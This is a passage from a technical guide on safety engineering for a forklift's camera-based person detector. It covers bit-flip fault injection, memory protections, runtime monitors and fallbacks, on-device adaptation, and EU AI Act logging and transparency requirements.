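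The failure rate is very uncertain because the experiment produced only two cases of wrong output. For the wider of the two beams, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval is 30 times the lower limit. All nine events began in this beam, which also hit the external memory chip. However, the researchers used the wider beam after the narrow one, when the board had already absorbed more radiation, so the memory chip is a plausible but unproven cause.

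Beam tests can also reveal failures that software injection misses. Nijsink and colleagues used their measured upset rate to inject memory faults in software, and these faults mostly made accuracy decline gradually. But in two of their six long beam runs, accuracy dropped abruptly. They suspect these drops involved faults outside the memory they had modelled. Software injection is still the sensible choice for most of the forklift team's tests, provided somebody has tested the same chip in a beam and looked for other kinds of failure.

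### How many faults to inject

Testing every possible fault would take too long, so the team takes a random sample. The usual formula for the number of injections is

n = N / (1 + e² × (N − 1) / (t² × p × (1 − p)))

Here N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, t depends on the confidence level and p is the expected share of harmful faults. If p is unknown, 0.5 is the safe choice because it gives the largest sample. For 16 million bits, 99% confidence (t = 2.576) and a margin of 1 percentage point, the formula gives about 16,600 injections. Doubling the memory would barely change this number because N is already so large.

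In *Analyzing the Single Event Upset Vulnerability of Binarized Neural Networks*, Souvatzoglou, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2024) checked this approach on a programmable chip that recognised handwritten digits. They first injected about 194,000 faults into the memory that configures the chip's circuits. About 93.6% had no effect on the output, 5% changed the output but not the answer, 1.2% crashed the system and 0.2% led to a wrong answer. A campaign with a 1-point margin of error gave similar results overall and for each layer. With a 5-point margin, some single-layer results differed noticeably. A 5-point margin requires only about 660 injections, which would produce one or two wrong answers at a rate of 0.2%.

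The margin of 1 point is for the worst case, when p is 0.5. The forklift's budget assumes that only 1% of upsets are dangerous. If the team finds the same percentage among the 16,600 faults, the margin shrinks to about 0.2 points. The dangerous rate would then be between about 130 and 190 FIT, assuming that the upset rate is correct.

Each injected fault also needs many test pictures, because it may affect only some of them. If the team replays 1,000 encounters of 13 frames for each fault, 16,600 faults require about 216 million runs of the network. At 45 ms per run, this takes 112 days on one truck's computer, or less than 14 hours on all 200 trucks.

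Choosing the sample more carefully can reduce this effort. *TreeFI* (Bires, Traiola and colleagues, 2026) uses the fact that the effect of a flip in an FP32 number depends on the original value. For example, flipping the highest exponent bit makes 0.5 enormous but turns 3 into practically zero. The method groups values that a flip affects similarly, then injects more faults into groups that are common or hard to predict. It needed on average about 45 times fewer injections than an existing sampling method for intermediate values and 11 times fewer for weights. The forklift's INT8 network would probably benefit less, because flipping a given bit of an integer always changes it by the same amount, either up or down.

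### Which bits and layers matter most

Flips can also build up if nobody reloads the weights. *SPINE* (Guimarães, Kersz and colleagues, 2026) studied this on an Arm Cortex-M3, a small processor for microcontrollers. Its three networks had between 840 and 3,744 weights and sorted satellite images into six types of land cover.

A debugging tool flipped one random bit in one layer, and the processor then classified all the test images. If every output matched the fault-free output, the tool flipped another bit and left the earlier ones flipped. Once an output differed, the researchers recorded the flips, reloaded the weights and started again. They repeated this until each layer had produced 100 errors.

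The layers closest to the input were the most vulnerable. The researchers also compared two ways of storing 4-bit weights. The "packed" layout puts two weights in each byte, while the "unpacked" layout gives each weight its own byte and leaves four bits unused. Packed weights tolerated fewer flips because every flip changed a bit that stored part of a weight.

However, the unpacked layout uses twice as much memory, so the same radiation causes twice as many flips. If half of them land in unused bits and have no effect, the used bits receive the same number of flips per hour in both layouts. The advantage of unpacked weights could therefore largely disappear if the team measures tolerance in hours instead of flips.

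In *SPINE*, low-order bits, which change a weight only slightly, caused most of the silent errors. Ma and Bloom found the opposite in simulated INT8 networks that predict quantities such as house prices, where the two highest of the eight bits caused 87% of the damage from single flips. Several differences between the studies could explain the conflicting results.

The most important difference is probably the definition of failure. Guimarães and colleagues count every output that differs from the fault-free one as a failure, whereas Ma and Bloom measure how much the average prediction error grows. A bit flip that barely pushes one borderline image into the wrong class counts fully in *SPINE*, but a similarly small change adds almost nothing to Ma and Bloom's measure. Flips in the sign bit of 8-bit weights also tended to crash the program in *SPINE*, so they didn't count as silent errors.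 Guimarães and colleagues don't explain why changing a weight would crash the program.

The number format also matters. In the unpacked 4-bit layout, the four low-order bits of each byte contain the entire weight, so they unsurprisingly cause the silent errors. In FP32, by contrast, flipping a high exponent bit can change a value enormously.

The fault model can also affect the result. In *SPINE*, an error may follow a series of flips, and the log lists the whole combination, including flips that may have been harmless. In *AFarePart*, Debnath, Guha and colleagues (2025) flipped only the lowest 4 bits of 16-bit numbers, so their experiments could not have shown that high-order bits are dangerous.

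Faults in the higher bits of integer weights usually do more damage, but there are many exceptions. Ma and Bloom cite a study, PrioriFI, in which a fault in a higher bit was often less harmful than one in a lower bit because later steps in the network masked the larger change. The forklift team should therefore inject faults into every bit position and count missed encounters, unnecessary slow-downs and crashes separately.

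### Comparing protections

The team can then choose protections for the faults that matter most. The costs for error-correcting memory and self-repair come from Ma and Bloom.

| Protection | What it covers | What it misses | Extra memory | Extra computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | one flipped bit per 64-bit word | larger bursts, faults in the arithmetic | 12.5% | almost none |
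| Periodic reload | flipped weights, after a delay | permanent faults, flips outside the weights | a clean copy in storage | a short pause for each reload |
| Range limits | values far outside the normal range | wrong values within the range | almost none | almost none |
| Selective duplication | transient faults in the repeated steps | corrupted weights that both runs read | depends on what is duplicated | the time for the repeated steps |
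| Self-repair | weights that stand out from their neighbours | most smaller changes | none permanently | about 150% |

**Error-correcting memory** stores 8 check bits with every 64 bits of data. It can correct one flipped bit in each 64-bit word and detect two. A single particle can flip several neighbouring cells, so many designs assign neighbouring cells to different words. With this protection, the forklift's weights would take up 18 megabits instead of 16. It has to be built into the hardware, and the board that Memon and colleagues tested did not have it in its main memory.

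**Periodic reload** limits how long a corrupted weight can do harm. Reloading every hour instead of every shift would reduce the average time a weight stays corrupted from four hours to 30 minutes. After each reload, the software should read the weights back and compare them with a stored checksum, which would reveal a stuck cell. Guimarães and colleagues suggest reloading only the most sensitive layers, because constant reloading takes time and energy.

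**Range limits** cut off any intermediate value larger than those seen in fault-free tests. They are useful for FP32, where one bit flip can create an enormous number. But an INT8 value can't leave its narrow range, and these limits made almost no difference in Ma and Bloom's tests of INT8 networks. On the USB accelerator, Kučerák and colleagues found some collapses in which the outputs reached the highest value the device could represent, which a range check would catch. In others, the outputs looked normal but only 23% of the answers matched those of the reloaded model.

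Kučerák and colleagues suggest detecting such collapses by occasionally processing a reference image with a known answer. The forklift could process a stored image in place of one camera frame every five minutes, or 1 frame in 3,000. A faulty system could still get a single image right by luck, so the software should rotate through several.

**Selective duplication** means running the most vulnerable steps twice and comparing the results. If the first layers take 9 of the network's 45 ms, the forklift could repeat them within its 10 ms reserve, but that would leave almost no time for other delays. The two runs also need separate copies of the weights, because a corrupted weight in a shared copy would produce the same wrong result twice.

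With three copies, the system can take a majority vote and keep working. In the chip that Nijsink and colleagues tested, triplicating the memory increased it from 36 to 108 kilobytes but added only about 5% more logic. Another check, for matrix multiplications, needs fewer resources. It adds a column that contains the sum of all the others, and if the corresponding output doesn't equal the sum of the other outputs, an error has occurred.

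**Self-repair** is the most experimental of these protections. Ma and Bloom train a network so that each row of weights roughly follows a combination of smooth waves. While the network runs, the software fits these waves to each row and replaces any weight that deviates strongly. The method detects many flips in the highest bit but very few in the second-highest, which caused 32% of the damage from single flips. It also requires about 2.5 times as many arithmetic operations, even if the software repairs the weights only once every 256 runs. If running time grew in proportion, the forklift's network would take about 112 ms and miss every deadline.

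Ma and Bloom compared self-repair with error-correcting memory at different levels of corruption. With up to 1% of the weight bits corrupted, error-correcting memory reduced the additional prediction error by about half compared with an unprotected network, while self-repair reduced it by about a quarter (both medians over six tasks). Over the full range of corruption levels, up to complete corruption, error-correcting memory had almost no effect, while self-repair still reduced the additional error by 28%.

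The forklift's expected error rate is far below those levels. At 0.01%, the lowest level in the comparison, 1,600 of its 16 million weight bits would be wrong, while the predicted rate in its budget is 6.4 upsets a year across all 200 trucks. Ma and Bloom see no need for their method on the ground or in ordinary aircraft. For the forklift, error-correcting memory and a reload at the start of every shift are the better choice, with reference images to catch faults that get past both.

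The team also has to test these protections by switching them on and injecting faults. A single flipped bit should appear in the memory's error log without changing the output. Two flipped bits in the same word should make the camera report a fault and the truck slow to walking pace. If the tester corrupts a whole layer after the checksum test, the next few reference images should trigger the same response.

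## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back safely

After every frame, the forklift's software has to decide whether to use the network's output, with no correct answer to compare it against. A watchdog catches late or missing results. For results that arrive on time but may be wrong, the forklift needs a monitor, a component that checks during operation whether to use the network's output. It also needs a fallback, a predefined safe action, such as slowing to walking pace, for when the monitor rejects an output.

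| Check | What it compares | Forklift example | Time scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | simple properties of the picture with their normal range | mud turns the picture almost uniformly grey | a few frames |
| Confidence | the network's score with a threshold | "person" scores 0.45, just below the threshold | one frame |
| Unfamiliar input | values inside the network with those from normal pictures | a worker crouches behind foil | one or a few frames |
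| Drift | averages over many frames with an earlier period | the lens slowly becomes scratched | hours to months |

These checks miss different problems. A model can give an uncertain score for a familiar scene, such as a dim aisle, and a score of 0.99 for "no person" in an unfamiliar one.

Sensor-health checks need the least computation. In *TERMon*, Sateesan and Dushku (2026) tested a monitor that flags an input if any of eight numbers leaves its normal range. One of them is the standard deviation of the picture's colour values, which takes only two running sums to compute. This check alone caught 82.4% of photographs with severely altered contrast while flagging 1% of normal ones. But even with all eight numbers, the monitor flagged only 15.3% of photographs with heavy fog and under 2.3% of blurred ones.

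### Calibrated confidence

Most classifiers turn their raw scores x into probabilities with the softmax formula, p_i = e^(x_i) / Σ e^(x_j). The highest probability is the network's confidence in its answer. A network is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers with 90% confidence are correct. Many networks are overconfident, and developers often correct this with temperature scaling. They divide the raw scores by a number T, which they fit on labelled pictures held out from training. For example, if the raw scores are 3 for "person" and 0 for "no person", T = 2 reduces the 3 to 1.5, and the probability of "person" falls from 0.95 to 0.82.

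The correction requires storing only one number and takes almost no time. But with only two classes, it doesn't change how the frames rank by likelihood of containing a person, so it can't separate missed people from empty aisles any better than before.

Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the remaining gap. The tester sorts N predictions into bins by confidence and calculates

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

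where n_m is the number of predictions in bin m. Suppose 800 of 1,000 frames have an average confidence of 95% and an accuracy of 93%, and the other 200 have 65% and 50%. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.02 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.046.

A low ECE doesn't make a detector useful. If people appear in 2% of frames, a network that outputs 0.02 for "person" on every frame has an ECE of zero and never finds anyone. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. Good calibration on clean images may not carry over to corrupted ones, as Ghanathe and Wilton (2024) found in *QUTE* with image classifiers of four sizes. The largest classifier's ECE rose from 0.06 on clean photographs to 0.43 on corrupted ones, while its accuracy fell from 89% to 25%. The next largest was slightly more accurate on the corrupted photographs and much less overconfident, with an ECE of 0.25.

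The team has to calibrate the build that runs on the truck. In *AI-Based On-Board Maritime Object Detection for Earth Observation Payload Data Reduction* (2026), quantizing a detector lowered the scores of three quarters of the ships that both the original and quantized versions found. At the same threshold, the share of ships found was about 8 percentage points lower with the quantized version. *Embedded Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Edge Devices* (2026) recommends versioning thresholds together with the model.

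A stricter threshold trades coverage, the share of inputs for which the system uses the output, for a lower error rate among those inputs. Suppose the network is wrong on 3% of frames. Rejecting the least confident 5% might halve the error rate among the rest, and rejecting 20% might reduce it to 0.5%. A heart monitor can send rejected recordings to a doctor, but the forklift has to slow down or rely on another sensor, so it quickly becomes useless as coverage falls.

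### Ensembles and QUTE

An ensemble compares several predictions for the same input and treats disagreement as a warning. In a deep ensemble, developers train the network several times from different random starting weights and run every copy. Three copies would take 135 ms on the forklift and need three times the memory for weights. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network repeatedly, switching off random parts each time. Ten runs would take 450 ms.

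An early-exit ensemble needs only one run of the network. It adds branches partway through the network that each produce an answer from the partly processed input. But the branches need extra layers to be accurate, and these layers take up memory.

QUTE, Ghanathe and Wilton's proposed method for microcontrollers, uses such branches only during training. The developers add several small output blocks at the end of the network and pair each with an early branch. Before every training step, the software copies each branch's weights into its paired block so that the blocks learn to respond differently. After training, the developers delete the branches, and the device averages the output blocks' predictions.

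These are the results on a microcontroller with 256 kilobytes of storage and 64 kilobytes of working memory.

| Method | Spoken words: size, time | Photographs: size, time |
|---|---|---|
| Single network | 84.8 KB, 161 ms | 187.5 KB, 291 ms |
| Deep ensemble of two | 111.3 KB, 321 ms | does not fit |
| Early-exit ensemble | 157.7 KB, 376 ms | does not fit |
| QUTE | 93.0 KB, 173 ms | 201.0 KB, 298 ms |

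QUTE added 2% to the running time for photographs and 8% for speech. The deep ensemble for photographs exceeded the chip's storage by only 1.9 kilobytes, so a slightly larger chip would have held it, but the ensemble would have taken twice as long to run. Adding too many output blocks to QUTE worsened its calibration, and larger networks needed extra layers.

*Detecting Unreliable Classifications from Quantized Models* (2026) treats disagreement between a model's FP32 and INT8 versions as a warning that a classification may be unreliable. The method requires running both versions, and the experiments used an Apple M4 Pro computer, so they don't show whether an edge device could handle the extra computation.

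### Conformal prediction and its guarantee

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of possible answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The *Good Practice Guide for quantifying uncertainties for machine learning models* (2026) describes the split version, which works with any trained model that already produces some measure of uncertainty. For the forklift, it could work like this:

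1. Set aside 999 labelled frames that played no part in training.
2. For each frame, calculate s = 1 − the probability that the network gave to the correct label.
3. For a permitted error rate α, sort the scores and take number (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit q. With n = 999 and α = 1%, this is the 990th smallest score. Suppose it is 0.62.
4. For each new frame, keep every label with a score of at most q, which here means a probability of at least 0.38.

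If "person" has a probability of 0.90, the set contains only "person". At 0.45, the set contains both labels, and the truck slows down. The method stores one number and makes one comparison per label.

The set contains the correct label at least 99% of the time, however poor the network is. But this guarantee requires the calibration frames and the new frame to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering is equally likely. Independent frames from the same conditions meet this requirement. Distribution shift violates it. For example, once the lens fogs up, the 999 clear frames no longer represent what the camera sees. Consecutive frames of one encounter aren't exchangeable with frames from other encounters either, so the team should calibrate on separate encounters.

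The guarantee also holds only on average. If people appear in 2% of frames, the sets could leave out "person" for half of those frames and still be correct 99% of the time. Calibrating frames with people separately solves this problem, but other groups can remain under-covered. In *Robust and Reliable AI for Predictive Quality in Semiconductor Materials Manufacturing* (2026), for example, coverage was especially low near the control limits, the values that matter most for accepting a product.

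High coverage can require large sets. For a program that diagnoses faults in edge systems, *From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) reports average sets of 1.68 possible causes at 90% coverage and 3.85 at 99%. *Foundations of Reliable Inference* (2026) warns that weak small models produce valid sets that are too large to be informative. With two labels, such a model would return both most of the time, so the forklift would usually move slowly.

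Online versions keep adjusting the limit as correct answers arrive. *Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (2026) shows that wrong feedback can also break their guarantee. The forklift gets hardly any feedback, and a driver's hard braking might indicate either a missed person or a dropped pallet.

### Distance from familiar inputs

A network can be confident about something it never met in training, so some monitors measure how unusual its internal values are. The developers run normal pictures through the network, record a list of values z from one or more layers, and calculate their mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the values vary together. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new input is

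D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

With a single value, D² is the squared number of standard deviations from the mean. The monitor flags the input if D² exceeds a threshold. The matrix has 64 entries for eight values and 53,824 entries for 232 values. The larger matrix takes up about 215 kilobytes at FP32.

Using more values doesn't necessarily help a monitor detect unfamiliar inputs. Sateesan and Dushku showed pictures of house numbers to a network trained on CIFAR-10 photographs. With a threshold that flagged 1% of normal photographs, the Mahalanobis distance detected 4.9% of the house numbers using eight values and 5.4% using 232. Their own monitor, which checks each of the eight values separately, detected 13.6%. All these monitors missed most of the house numbers because difficult but normal photographs produced similar values to them.

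Another approach trains a separate small network as a filter. Deep Support Vector Data Description (Deep SVDD) maps normal inputs close to a fixed point and uses an input's squared distance from that point as the warning score. In *Robust Remote ECG Monitoring under Energy Constraints*, Ibrahim, Meijer and colleagues (2026) tested it on ECG recordings, some with added noise and some with a type of disease that they had left out of training. Compared with a narrow classifier that never rejected anything, the filter increased the share of correctly classified or correctly rejected recordings by 15.0 to 19.4 percentage points.

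They also measured each network's energy use on a microcontroller's main processor. The filter and classifier together needed an estimated 1.93–6.99 millijoules per recording, compared with 8.76–17.51 for deep ensembles and 52.53 for Monte Carlo dropout. These figures are for the settings that did best on the test data, which a developer wouldn't know in advance, and leave out some of the score calculations. On the chip's neural accelerator, dropout detected unseen diseases slightly better than the filter with an energy budget of 10 millijoules or more.

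The saving comes from running the filter first. If the filter uses energy E_f, the classifier uses E_c and the filter rejects a share r of inputs, the average is

E = E_f + (1 − r) × E_c

If a filter rejects 10% of recordings, it saves energy compared with the classifier alone only if it uses less than a tenth of the classifier's energy, E_c. Dropout with ten runs always uses 10 × E_c, so even a much larger filter can use less energy than dropout. Sending rejected recordings to a doctor also uses energy, but a rejected recording may well show a disease that needs attention.

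A separate detector also takes time. On a Jetson AGX Xavier, the detector in *Cycle-Aware Autoencoder with Cross-SignalConsistency for Railway Door Anomaly Detection* (2026) took 5.0 ms on average and at most 8.9 ms. That is negligible for a door that takes several seconds to close, but it would use up most of the forklift's 10 ms reserve.

### The alarm budget

Researchers often report the false-alarm rate at 95% detection, which is the share of normal inputs that the monitor flags when its threshold is set to flag 95% of unfamiliar inputs. Many papers instead report the share of unfamiliar inputs that the monitor accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of normal inputs, which fixes the false-alarm rate at 5%.

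At a 5% false-alarm rate, the forklift's monitor would raise 1,800 false alarms an hour over 36,000 frames. The specification allows one unnecessary slow-down an hour, or eight per shift, and the network's own false detections account for most of that allowance. If the team allots the monitor one slow-down per shift of 288,000 frames, the monitor may cause about 3.5 false alarms per million frames.

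The area under the ROC curve (AUROC), a common summary measure, is a poor guide at such strict settings. It is the probability that a random unfamiliar input gets a higher warning score than a random normal one. In Sateesan and Dushku's tests, one score had a seemingly respectable AUROC of 0.836 for house numbers but detected only 2.8% of them at a false-alarm rate of 1%. *VOLTA* (2026) adds that testing with only one familiar and one unfamiliar dataset, such as CIFAR-10 and house numbers, can give unreliable estimates.

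The team can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged frames before the truck slows down. If frames are independent and the monitor flags each normal one with probability p, a rule that requires at least two flags in the last three frames raises an alarm with probability 3p²(1 − p) + p³. The table shows how many frames per shift would trigger an alarm, though one alarm can cover several frames.

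| Rule | Frames with false alarms per shift, p = 5% | p = 1% | Minimum extra delay | Distance at 3 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One frame | 14,400 | 2,880 | none | none |
| Two of the last three | 2,088 | 86 | 0.1 s | 0.3 m |
| Four of the last six | 25 | 0.04 | 0.3 s | 0.9 m |
| Five in a row | 0.09 | 0.00003 | 0.4 s | 1.2 m |

The weak assumption is again that frames are independent. If a flagged normal frame has a 50% chance of being followed by another, the "five in a row" rule at p = 5% triggers on about 900 frames per shift instead of 0.09. A single odd-looking pallet could cause this. The team therefore has to test each rule on continuous recordings from normal shifts.

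Smoothing also delays real alarms by more than the minimum, because the monitor rarely flags every bad frame. In Sateesan and Dushku's tests with corrupted weights, their monitor flagged 66.5% of inputs in the harmful case that was hardest to detect. They calculated that the "four of the last six" rule would have a 93.6% chance of catching it within 12 inputs. At that flag rate, "five in a row" would need 20 frames on average, during which the truck travels 6 metres. Sateesan and Dushku couldn't assess detection of harmful corruption in INT8 weights, because even 500 random bit flips barely reduced their INT8 network's accuracy.

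These rules suit a muddy lens or a corrupted weight, which affects every frame until somebody fixes it. An encounter with a crouching worker may provide only 13 frames, which is too few for a weak detector with a strict alarm limit. The measured results don't support relying on a monitor to catch every person the network misses, so the truck still needs its laser scanner.

### Drift over many inputs

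A signal too weak to identify a single unfamiliar frame can still reveal a lasting change over many frames. If a monitor flags 1% of normal frames and 13.6% of unfamiliar ones, a lasting change would raise its flags from about 1 in 100 frames to about 14 in 100.

Ghanathe and Wilton averaged the confidence of the last 100 predictions, which would span ten seconds on the forklift, and raised an alarm if the average fell below a threshold. They counted an alarm as correct if accuracy over the same window was at least three standard deviations below normal. They scored each method by the area under the precision-recall curve, which combines the share of alarms that were correct with the share of accuracy drops detected and has a maximum of 1. QUTE scored 0.63 on corrupted handwritten digits and 0.61 on corrupted speech, compared with 0.54 and 0.52 for a single network. Its alarms are still too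 unreliable to slow a truck without other evidence.

A running total is often enough to detect changes over weeks. Suppose the monitor normally flags 1% of frames per shift. After each shift, the software adds the flagged percentage minus 1.5 to the total and resets the total to zero if it becomes negative. If the rate rises to 2%, the total grows by 0.5 per shift and reaches an alarm limit of 2 after four shifts. The software needs to store only one number, and the response can be a lens inspection instead of a slow-down.

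Such an alarm shows that something has changed, but not that the network is making more mistakes. New lamps may trigger it without causing more mistakes, and the new rule about seated drivers wouldn't trigger it at all.

### A simpler controller takes over

The Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026) traces to a 2001 paper by Sha, combines a capable controller that engineers can't fully verify with a simple one that they can. A decision module hands control to the simple controller when the system approaches the limit of safe operation. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller doesn't have to do everything the capable one does. For example, the forklift's laser scanner can stop the truck for a person or a pallet without distinguishing between them.

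The decision module must switch to the simple controller while that controller can still prevent a collision. If the scanner and brakes take 0.2 seconds to respond, a truck at 3 metres a second travels 0.6 metres before braking and 2.25 metres while braking. The module must therefore intervene when an obstacle in the truck's path is still at least 2.85 metres away, whatever the network's output.

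Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier version for driverless cars, Perception Simplex. Its safety layer uses a conventional laser-based detector with a provable limit. The detector is guaranteed to find an obstacle at distance x if its height y satisfies

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.05 and b = 0.1 metres, an outstretched leg 20 centimetres high is certain to be detected only within 2 metres. To stop in that distance, the forklift could travel at no more than about 2.4 metres a second. The guarantee covers whether an obstacle exists, not what it is, and holds only under the conditions assumed in the proof.

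This design makes the vehicle overly cautious because the safety layer can respond only with a full stop. In the new design, the safety layer first sends its constraints to the machine-learning layer and requests another plan. The vehicle follows the new plan if it meets the constraints; otherwise, the safety layer takes over. A forklift could then steer around a pallet instead of stopping in front of it.

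### Causes that blind both model and monitor

A monitor adds little if it fails in the same situations as the network. For instance, QUTE's output blocks all receive the same processed picture from the earlier layers. If those layers have filtered out the crouching worker, every block can classify the aisle as empty.

| Shared cause | What can happen | Possible protection |
|---|---|---|
| Same lens | mud hides the person from both | a laser scanner, a lens check |
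| Same training pictures | foil or crouching people confuse both | tests with people the network misses |
| Same processor | a busy program delays both | a timeout in the drive unit |
| Same power supply | both switch off | brakes that engage when power fails |

Identical copies of the software share every design fault, and *GURU* names design diversity as the established defence. Diversity has limits, since thick airborne dust can affect both a camera and a laser.

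Bansal and colleagues use a graph to trace how faults spread through a vehicle's software. They call two functions independent if no path in the graph leads from one to the other. In their example, lane detection and obstacle detection are independent even though they use the same sensor data. Neither can pass a fault to the other, but a dirty sensor could still make both fail at once. The forklift team therefore also has to trace each function back to its sensor, power supply and training data.

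The team should also measure how often the monitor catches the network's actual misses. Suppose it flags 95% of foggy frames but responds in time in only 20% of the encounters that the network misses. A miss rate of 1 in 1,000 then falls to 0.8 in 1,000, much less than the twentyfold reduction someone might infer from the 95% figure.

### Testing from the first bad frame to the safe state

A monitor can detect a problem correctly and still leave the truck too little room to slow down. In this example, the monitor flags every bad frame and uses the "four of the last six" rule. The truck brakes at 2 metres per second squared to a walking pace of 1.4 metres per second.

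| Stage | Time | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Image processing and brake response | 0.4 s | 1.2 m |
| Three more flagged frames | 0.3 s | 0.9 m |
| Braking to walking pace | 0.8 s | 1.8 m |
| Total | 1.5 s | 3.9 m |

The team can check this on a closed track by spreading dust on the lens, driving out of the cold store or covering the camera. Sending an artificial alarm to the drive unit would test only the last stage. An external recorder should log when the problem begins, when the monitor flags it, when the command arrives and when the truck reaches walking pace. To support a claim that the chain fails in at most 1 of 100 cases, the team needs 299 successful trials for each cause.

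Some trials should begin with a fault in the fallback, such as a covered laser scanner or a disconnected alarm. Otherwise, the fault could stay hidden until the truck needs the fallback. The team also has to test the return to normal speed. If one unflagged frame were enough for the truck to speed up, a score near the threshold could make it speed up and slow down repeatedly, so the software might require five seconds without a flag.

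False alarms aren't independent, so the test shifts should come from different trucks, sites and seasons. If the alarms were independent, three shifts without one would be enough to support a limit of one per shift at 95% confidence.

### Adapting the model on the device

The device could adjust the network to unfamiliar pictures instead of rejecting them. In test-time adaptation, the device collects unlabelled pictures, uses the network's own predictions in place of correct labels and changes some of the weights. One method, TENT, makes the predictions more certain. Another, SHOT, groups similar pictures, assigns each group a label and trains the network on those labels.

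Danilowski, Chatterjee and Ghosh (2025), in *BoTTA*, tested five such methods under the constraints of edge devices. They adapted each network to a limited number of pictures, then froze it and tested it on a larger set. SHOT usually worked best. On photographs with severe noise, one network's accuracy rose from 27% without adaptation to 37% after 128 pictures, about 47% after 256 and about 74% after 8,192. With 64 pictures or fewer, no method helped much.

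More data didn't always help SHOT. With another type of network, doubling the pictures from 4,096 to 8,192 lowered its accuracy from 80% to 72%. When the pictures contained many kinds of damage, SHOT did worse than no adaptation because it assigned wrong labels across the mixed groups. Its accuracy was 79.9% with one kind of damage and 39.1% when three kinds overlapped in every picture. The pictures with overlapping damage were harder to begin with, so the drop alone doesn't show that adaptation did harm. But a warehouse camera can easily encounter darkness, dust and motion blur in a single shift.

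On a Raspberry Pi, SHOT raised peak memory use by only 8%, but it has to calculate weight updates, which ordinary INT8 inference software usually can't do. Danilowski and colleagues therefore recommend adapting periodically, when the device has resources to spare. They also warn that methods like TENT can increase a network's confidence in wrong answers, which would undermine any monitor that relies on confidence.

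The main objection is that changing the weights creates a new build. If all 200 forklifts adapt separately, the company has 200 builds, and staging 2,995 encounters for each would take about 20,000 hours in total for a single slice. There is also a legal difficulty, because the Machinery Regulation's phrase "self-evolving behaviour" plainly fits a network that retrains itself.

A company that still wants adaptation could set these limits:

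- The truck adapts only while it is charging, and the weights then stay frozen.
- Only a small, named group of weights may change, and never the monitor or the fallback.
- The truck replays 1,000 recorded encounters from every slice and rejects the new version if it misses anyone the released build detected.
- The released build stays on the truck, which returns to it if the monitor flags more frames than before.

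Replaying 1,000 encounters takes about 22 minutes per slice and would reveal serious damage, but it can't show that the new version meets the limit of 1 miss in 1,000. These limits therefore suit a phone's speech recognition, where a mistake is usually harmless, better than a forklift. The forklift company could instead prepare two builds, one for the cold store and one for the rest of the warehouse, and switch between them using a signal at the door. It would have to test both, but neither would change afterwards.

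## Specifying and testing transparency

Transparency is easier to test when it is divided by who needs which information. When dust on the lens makes the monitor slow the truck, the driver sees only an empty aisle and a truck at walking pace. A message such as "Camera dirty: clean lens" would tell the driver enough, but it wouldn't help a buyer comparing cameras or an investigator after a collision. *Establishing and evaluating trustworthy AI* (Kowald, Scher et al., 2024) treats transparency and explainability as a single requirement. Of the 183 publications it reviewed, 47 dealt with that requirement, more than dealt with any of the other five it studied.

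### What each person needs to know

All the requirements in this table are invented.

| Person | Needs | Testable requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Driver | current status and limits | The display reports a camera problem within 1 second, and at least 90% of drivers can then say how the truck will behave, at 95% confidence, in trials on a parked truck. |
| Buyer | tested performance | Using only the datasheet, at least 90% of site managers can work out the miss rate to expect at their own site to within 10%, at 95% confidence. |
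| Investigator | records | Using only the truck's records, an investigator who wasn't present correctly reconstructs at least 90% of staged incidents, at 95% confidence. |
| Engineer | reasons for an output | When testers plant a known cause in a picture, the explanation ranks its region among the top 5 of 49 in at least 90% of pictures, at 95% confidence. |

Under the zero-failure rule, meeting each requirement takes 29 successes in a row. The buyer's test would expose a datasheet that gives only an average. In the earlier example of sites A and B, a manager at site B who relied on site A's average would expect fewer than a quarter of the misses that actually occur.

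### Articles 12 and 13 of the AI Act

The European Commission's *Article 13*, an online copy of the law as amended in July 2026, requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it properly. A deployer is the organisation that uses the system, which here means the warehouse company and not the driver. The instructions for use must include:

- the intended purpose and the foreseeable risks
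- the tested levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and the circumstances that could change them
- where appropriate, the performance for particular groups of people
- the necessary hardware, the expected lifetime and the maintenance, including software updates
- where relevant, how to collect, store and interpret the logs

The instructions must also be "concise" and "complete", which is difficult in a single document. A table of 12 slices suits a site manager, but a driver needs only half a page.

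The article is less demanding about explanations of individual outputs, since the instructions have to describe the system's ability to provide them only "where applicable". The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* lists explanation methods among the engineering practices that can help a provider comply, but a camera without an explanation method could probably comply too.

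According to the European Commission's *Article 12*, high-risk systems must be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the product after its sale and monitor its operation. For most systems, the article doesn't specify what to record or how often, but logs for remote biometric identification must include the start and end of each use, the reference database, the inputs that led to a match and the people who verified the results.

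The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests logging each of the model's results, which can reveal drift and inputs that cause unwanted behaviour. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are insufficient when people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles or poor oversight. The forklift's log should therefore also record what the driver did. Deployers must keep their logs for at least six months, according to datenschutz notizen's *AI Logging under the EU AI Act*.

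Like Articles 9 and 15, these two articles don't bind the maker of the forklift's camera directly, but the Machinery Regulation has its own rules on records. According to the text on EUR-Lex, a machine must be able to show at any time which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of any change to that software. A log of interventions and of safety software uploaded after the sale must remain available for five years after each upload. Machines with "self-evolving" behaviour must also record data about their safety decisions and keep it for one year. This last rule may not apply to the forklift's frozen network, but a year of compact records takes so little storage that the company can keep them anyway.

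### From model cards to sensor datasheets

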